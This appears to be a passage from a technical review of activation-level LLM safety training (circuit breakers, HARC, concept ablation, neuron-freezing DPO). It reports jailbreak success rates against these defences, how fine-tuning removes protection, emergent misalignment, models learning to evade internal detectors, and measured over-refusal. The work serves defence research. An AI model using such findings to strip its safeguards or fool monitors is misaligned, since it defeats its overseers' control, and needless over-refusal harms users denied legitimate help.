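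The steering results suggest how both locations could matter. In Gemma after reasoning SFT, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26 of 42 cut attack success by 18.8 points, compared with 5.2 points at later layers, where patching had larger effects. A change in the middle of the network can affect everything later layers compute, even if only the layers near the end determine the wording of the refusal. Applying Chaudhury's swap to the nine models, with each base model as the source or target, would show whether the three objectives make their changes at the same depth.

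## Penalties placed on internal activations instead of outputs

SFT, reasoning SFT and ORPO all calculate a loss from a model's text, and gradient descent determines which layers change. A developer can also calculate a loss from the activations at a chosen layer. This lets them decide in advance where the model should react differently to harmful content, and along which direction in activation space.

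Methods that penalize internal activations have made models more resistant to many jailbreaks with little reduction in general ability. However, their effects are less exact than one would expect from their formulas. The method with the best balance of results combines an activation loss with ordinary output penalties.

### How a loss acts on an activation

Suppose the residual stream at layer 20 is h = (3, 4), and a designer wants to weaken whatever the direction d = (1, 0) represents. The penalty (h·d)² equals 9, and its gradient with respect to h is (6, 0), so it pushes only the first number down. The gradient of an output loss at the same point would depend on how later layers use h, so it would usually push on both numbers.

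In the feed-forward layer that writes to this point, the update rule for key vectors does not change the key of a neuron with the value vector (0, 1), because g·v = 0. A neuron with the value vector (1, 0) has g·v = 6, so the update will make it activate less on similar inputs.

A loss on the activations at layer 20 gives no gradient to later layers, because they can't affect those activations. It does train layer 20 and all earlier layers, unless the designer freezes them. The designer chooses which activations must change, but not which of the unfrozen weights produce the change. Those weights also process harmless prompts, so these methods usually need a second loss that limits how much the model changes on harmless text.

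### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced a method called representation rerouting. They argued that refusal training leaves a model's harmful states accessible to any attack that gets past the initial refusal. Their method therefore changes the activations that occur while the model processes harmful answers. It trains LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to frozen weights, using two losses:

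rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h_new − h_old‖ on harmless text

If the original activation is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 0.96. The rerouting loss reaches zero when the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, as (4, −3) is. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so the output may be gibberish or a refusal.

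For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20. They often removed the harmful request from the training text and kept only the answer, since the request would have triggered the model's existing refusal. The average attack success rate over ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. In the condition where the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model, it fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's score on a chat benchmark hardly changed, but its refusal rate on a set of ordinary conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

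They also used the same data to train a detector that stops the model when its activations look harmful. Across five of the conditions, average attack success was 32.6% with no defence, 6.8% with a small neural network as the detector, and 3.1% with rerouting. The detector therefore provided much of the benefit without changing the model, although none of the attacks tried to fool it.

Zou and colleagues called the method attack-agnostic, but later tests contradict this. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) improved an attack that optimises the model's input vectors directly instead of choosing words, and raised its success rate to 100%. The original paper had reported 9.6% for this kind of attack on Llama. The attack requires access to the model's weights, but Crescendo, which leads up to a harmful request over several messages, does not. *A Representation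 Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts against the Llama trained with this method, only slightly less often than against the original Llama. Chu and colleagues found that the Llama 3 version responded safely to only 65% of 100 prompts with adversarial suffixes.

### HARC's coupling loss

Rerouting moves harmful activations away from their old values without specifying new ones. HARC, a method from July 2026, instead trains models to activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions on every harmful prompt, because a jailbreak can suppress one and leave the other active. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that a role-play jailbreak suppressed refusal but not harmfulness, while PAIR, which rewords requests, suppressed harmfulness but not refusal.

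Let p_harm be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the last token of the request. Let p_ref be the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at a chat-template token after the request. The losses are

harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

If a harmful prompt has cosines of 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is (0.5 − 0.4) + (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5, mostly from the weak refusal signal. The loss is zero once both cosines reach 0.5. A second pair of losses applies the same calculation to the average activation over the first 32 response tokens, using directions extracted from responses.

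HARC also uses two output penalties: the SFT loss on example refusals and a KL penalty on responses to harmless prompts. The KL penalty has ten times the weight of any other term.

Despite the name "coupling", no term in the loss ties the two directions together, and a model can satisfy each half separately. Chua and colleagues say the coupling arises indirectly, as training reshapes the activations and they re-estimate the directions every 200 steps.

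### Which layers change

To choose layers, Chua and colleagues calculate

score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the response) × |cos(harm in the prompt, harm in the response)| × |cos(refusal in the prompt, refusal in the response)|

A layer scores highly if it keeps harm and refusal apart but represents each of them similarly in the prompt and in the response. For example, cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 give a score of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.19. Training starts with the two highest-scoring layers and expands to four, which were layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

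After training, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was much higher in the trained layers, peaking at layer 27 in Llama. It stayed high in later layers, which receive the trained layers' output, and changed very little in earlier ones.

Chua and colleagues attribute the small change in earlier layers to gradients not flowing back to them. This can't be right, because backpropagation from layer 27 reaches every layer before it, and the number of trainable parameters (84 million) matches a setup with adapters in all 32 layers. More likely, the earlier weights did change, but nothing in the loss rewarded bringing the two directions together at that depth. It's also unclear whether the higher cosine similarity makes the model safer, since no experiment varied it independently.

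### Safety, over-refusal and capability

The main test used four kinds of jailbreak with 100 prompts each. The harm score in the table is a judge model's average rating, rescaled from 0 to 1. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refuses, and capability is the average score on five benchmarks. RepBend, another activation method, pushes activations on unsafe prompts away from their original values.

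| Method | Llama: harm | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: capability | Qwen: harm | Qwen: over-refusal | Qwen: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| SFT | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 | 0.257 | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 | 0.324 | 16.5% | 0.703 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 | 0.509 | 5.7% | 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 | 0.019 | 100.0% | 0.462 |
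| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.660 | 0.260 | 5.7% | 0.711 |

HARC has the best balance in both models. Its lead over circuit breakers is small in Llama, where circuit breakers refused fewer harmless prompts on a second test (5.4% against HARC's 8.1%). The lead is large in Qwen, but Chua and colleagues had to retune circuit breakers for that model and got only a partial effect.

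The comparison with DPO is uneven because DPO trained on a different dataset and for about 188 steps, compared with HARC's 4,000. A separate experiment adds HARC's loss terms in stages, so it is more informative about output and activation penalties. It averages harm over three of the four jailbreaks.

| Loss terms | Llama: harm | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: harm | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
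| Refusal examples only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal examples and KL penalty | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Same, plus coupling in the prompt | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| All terms | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Most of the improvement in over-refusal comes from the KL penalty, which applies to the model's outputs. That penalty also makes the model less safe, but the coupling losses more than offset this, roughly halving the harm score. Applying the coupling losses to the response as well as the prompt doesn't make the model any safer on average, though it slightly reduces over-refusal.

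HARC also worked on larger models. The harm score on all four jailbreaks fell from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen-2.5-72B. Capability was nearly unchanged in both, but Qwen-2.5-72B refused 14.8% of the harmless prompts on the second over-refusal test, up from 2.7%.

### Why HARC fails on disguised code

HARC's weakest result was on CodeAttack, which hides a harmful request inside a code-completion task. It lowered the harm score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in the smaller Llama, and from 0.417 to 0.340 in the smaller Qwen. Activations at the end of these prompts are nearly at right angles to both the harmfulness and refusal directions, so they look much like activations for harmless prompts. This remained true after training, while activations for the role-play and PAIR jailbreaks moved towards those for ordinary harmful requests.

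Chua and colleagues say that the coupling loss gets almost no gradient on such inputs, because its gradient scales with how far the activation already points along each direction. The formula implies the opposite. For a direction d of length 1, the gradient of the cosine p with respect to the activation h is

(d − p × h/‖h‖) / ‖h‖

The gradient's length is √(1 − p²)/‖h‖, which is greatest when p = 0. If CodeAttack prompts had been in the training data and labelled as harmful, the loss would have given them a gradient of this maximum length.

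The training data contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts, so HARC's effect on them depends on generalisation from other harmful requests. In the toy example, a single update had no effect on a prompt at right angles to the training prompt, and something similar probably happens here. The loss on harmless prompts may further limit HARC's effect by keeping activations that resemble CodeAttack's from changing.

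Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised prompts when extracting the directions. Adding them to the harmful training prompts might help more. DPO did better than HARC on CodeAttack in Llama, with a harm score of 0.157, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless XSTest prompts, so it may have scored better only because it refused more prompts of every kind.

### Fine-tuning without an unwanted concept

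Researchers can also use a direction found in a model's activations to limit what the model learns from its data. Models trained on insecure code sometimes give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an example of emergent misalignment. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious elsewhere.

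They first fine-tuned a model normally and found the main directions in which its activations had changed. They inspected text that activated each direction strongly and picked out those related to misaligned concepts, such as crime or violence. Then they restarted the fine-tuning and removed the chosen directions at every step:

h → h − (h·d) d

If the removed direction is d = (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and a gradient of (2, 5) becomes (0, 5). The model can't use this direction to predict the code, so strengthening that direction wouldn't lower the loss, which is still the ordinary prediction loss on the output. The removal is used only during training.

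Misaligned answers were 18 times rarer than with normal fine-tuning in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 6 times rarer in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Training on fewer examples gave a worse trade-off, and removing random directions worked less well.

The explanation is less settled than the result. Setting a model's activations along a direction to zero can shift them substantially, because their normal value may be far from zero. This could push the model towards misalignment during training, leaving it less misalignment to learn from the data. In follow-up tests, Casademunt and colleagues separated the effect of changing activations from that of blocking gradients. Changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method in one model but not at all in the other, where blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit.

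Neel Nanda (2026) gives a reason to expect methods like this to work better than direct penalties in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*. If a model can do well on its task only by defeating an intervention, training will push it towards doing so. Here the model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious, so the intervention only has to make that solution the easier one.

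The method requires someone to interpret the directions for each new model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether the method scales across model families and sizes. The version that worked best on emergent misalignment used no sparse autoencoder, so the paper's claim that the method needs a new one for each model is too strong.

### Training a model to refuse without its safety neurons

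Zhao and colleagues made a base model refuse by training only its safety neurons. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) instead freeze those neurons and train the rest of the model to refuse without them. They aim to make disabling a few components less effective at removing refusal.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko located the neurons with TwinBreak, an existing attack that compares activations on pairs of nearly identical harmful and harmless prompts. It switches off the 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer whose activations differ most, and repeats this process five times. They then fine-tuned the model with DPO on 1,000 safety pairs and 1,000 other examples, gradually switching off more of the located neurons during training until all of them were off. Finally, they switched the neurons back on.

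The penalty therefore still applies to outputs, and knowledge of the model's internals determines only which components can help satisfy it. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for attacks on the finished models, where higher means more harmful. The researchers reran each attack's search on the new model.

| Model | TwinBreak: before → after | Refusal direction removed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
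| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Tripling the number of TwinBreak rounds raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The models also became more resistant to ten kinds of reworded prompt, though the training data contained no such prompts. In Llama-3-8B, the average success rate of these prompts fell from 48% to 18%.

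Gemma's TwinBreak score was 0.52 after plain DPO, 0.50 when random neurons were switched off during training, and 0.38 when all the located neurons were switched off from the start. Both the choice of neurons and the gradual schedule seem to matter. Some of the gap may be noise, because doubling the training time unexpectedly worsened the score from 0.23 to 0.32.

Over-refusal changed by at most four percentage points, but this is a lenient measure because training used 150 prompts from XSTest and the test used the other 100. MMLU accuracy changed by at most about three points.

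Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they did not directly measure how widely refusal is now spread. A simple check would be to switch off only the original neurons in the finished model.

### Comparing output and activation penalties

An activation loss gives more precise control than an output loss over where a model changes, but less over what it writes. HARC needs both because its coupling loss does not train the model to write a refusal. Controlling the location also helps only if the loss has a stopping point. Rerouting stops at a right angle and HARC at a cosine of 0.5, whereas RepBend rewards ever larger changes on unsafe prompts, much as unlearning keeps lowering the likelihood of a rejected response. This may partly explain why RepBend refused almost everything.

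An output KL penalty is poor at separating wanted from unwanted learning. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice. Across nine such experiments, a KL penalty on neutral text had the worst trade-off of all the methods between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, even with its strength tuned for each experiment. Concept ablation did better but still fell short of the best methods. However, Riché and colleagues used a modified version of concept ablation, and their averages are highly uncertain.

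Penalizing activations instead of outputs does not make the resulting protection harder to remove. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama models on harmful answers, HARC's protection disappeared after about 160 examples, much as SFT's did. Circuit breakers kept some of their protection until about 400 examples, perhaps because rerouting alters more of the residual stream. HARC may therefore be easier to reverse because of the same precision that limits its side effects.

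Defences rank differently against attacks that disable components. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko retested circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B with NeuroStrike, which uses probes to find safety neurons and removes them. The harm score was 0.84 without a defence, 0.79 with circuit breakers and 0.03 with their own method, which relies on a loss on the model's outputs. On reworded prompts, circuit breakers did slightly better than that method, with an attack success rate of 16%.

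Activation penalties can also protect refusal during later training for other purposes. *RefusalGuard* (2026) penalises changes to activations along refusal-related components during fine-tuning, and reports large safety gains with little loss of usefulness at moderate penalty strengths. A concern with all such methods is that training against an internal detector can make it less reliable. *The Obfuscation Atlas* warns that the model may learn to evade the detector while continuing the unwanted behaviour.
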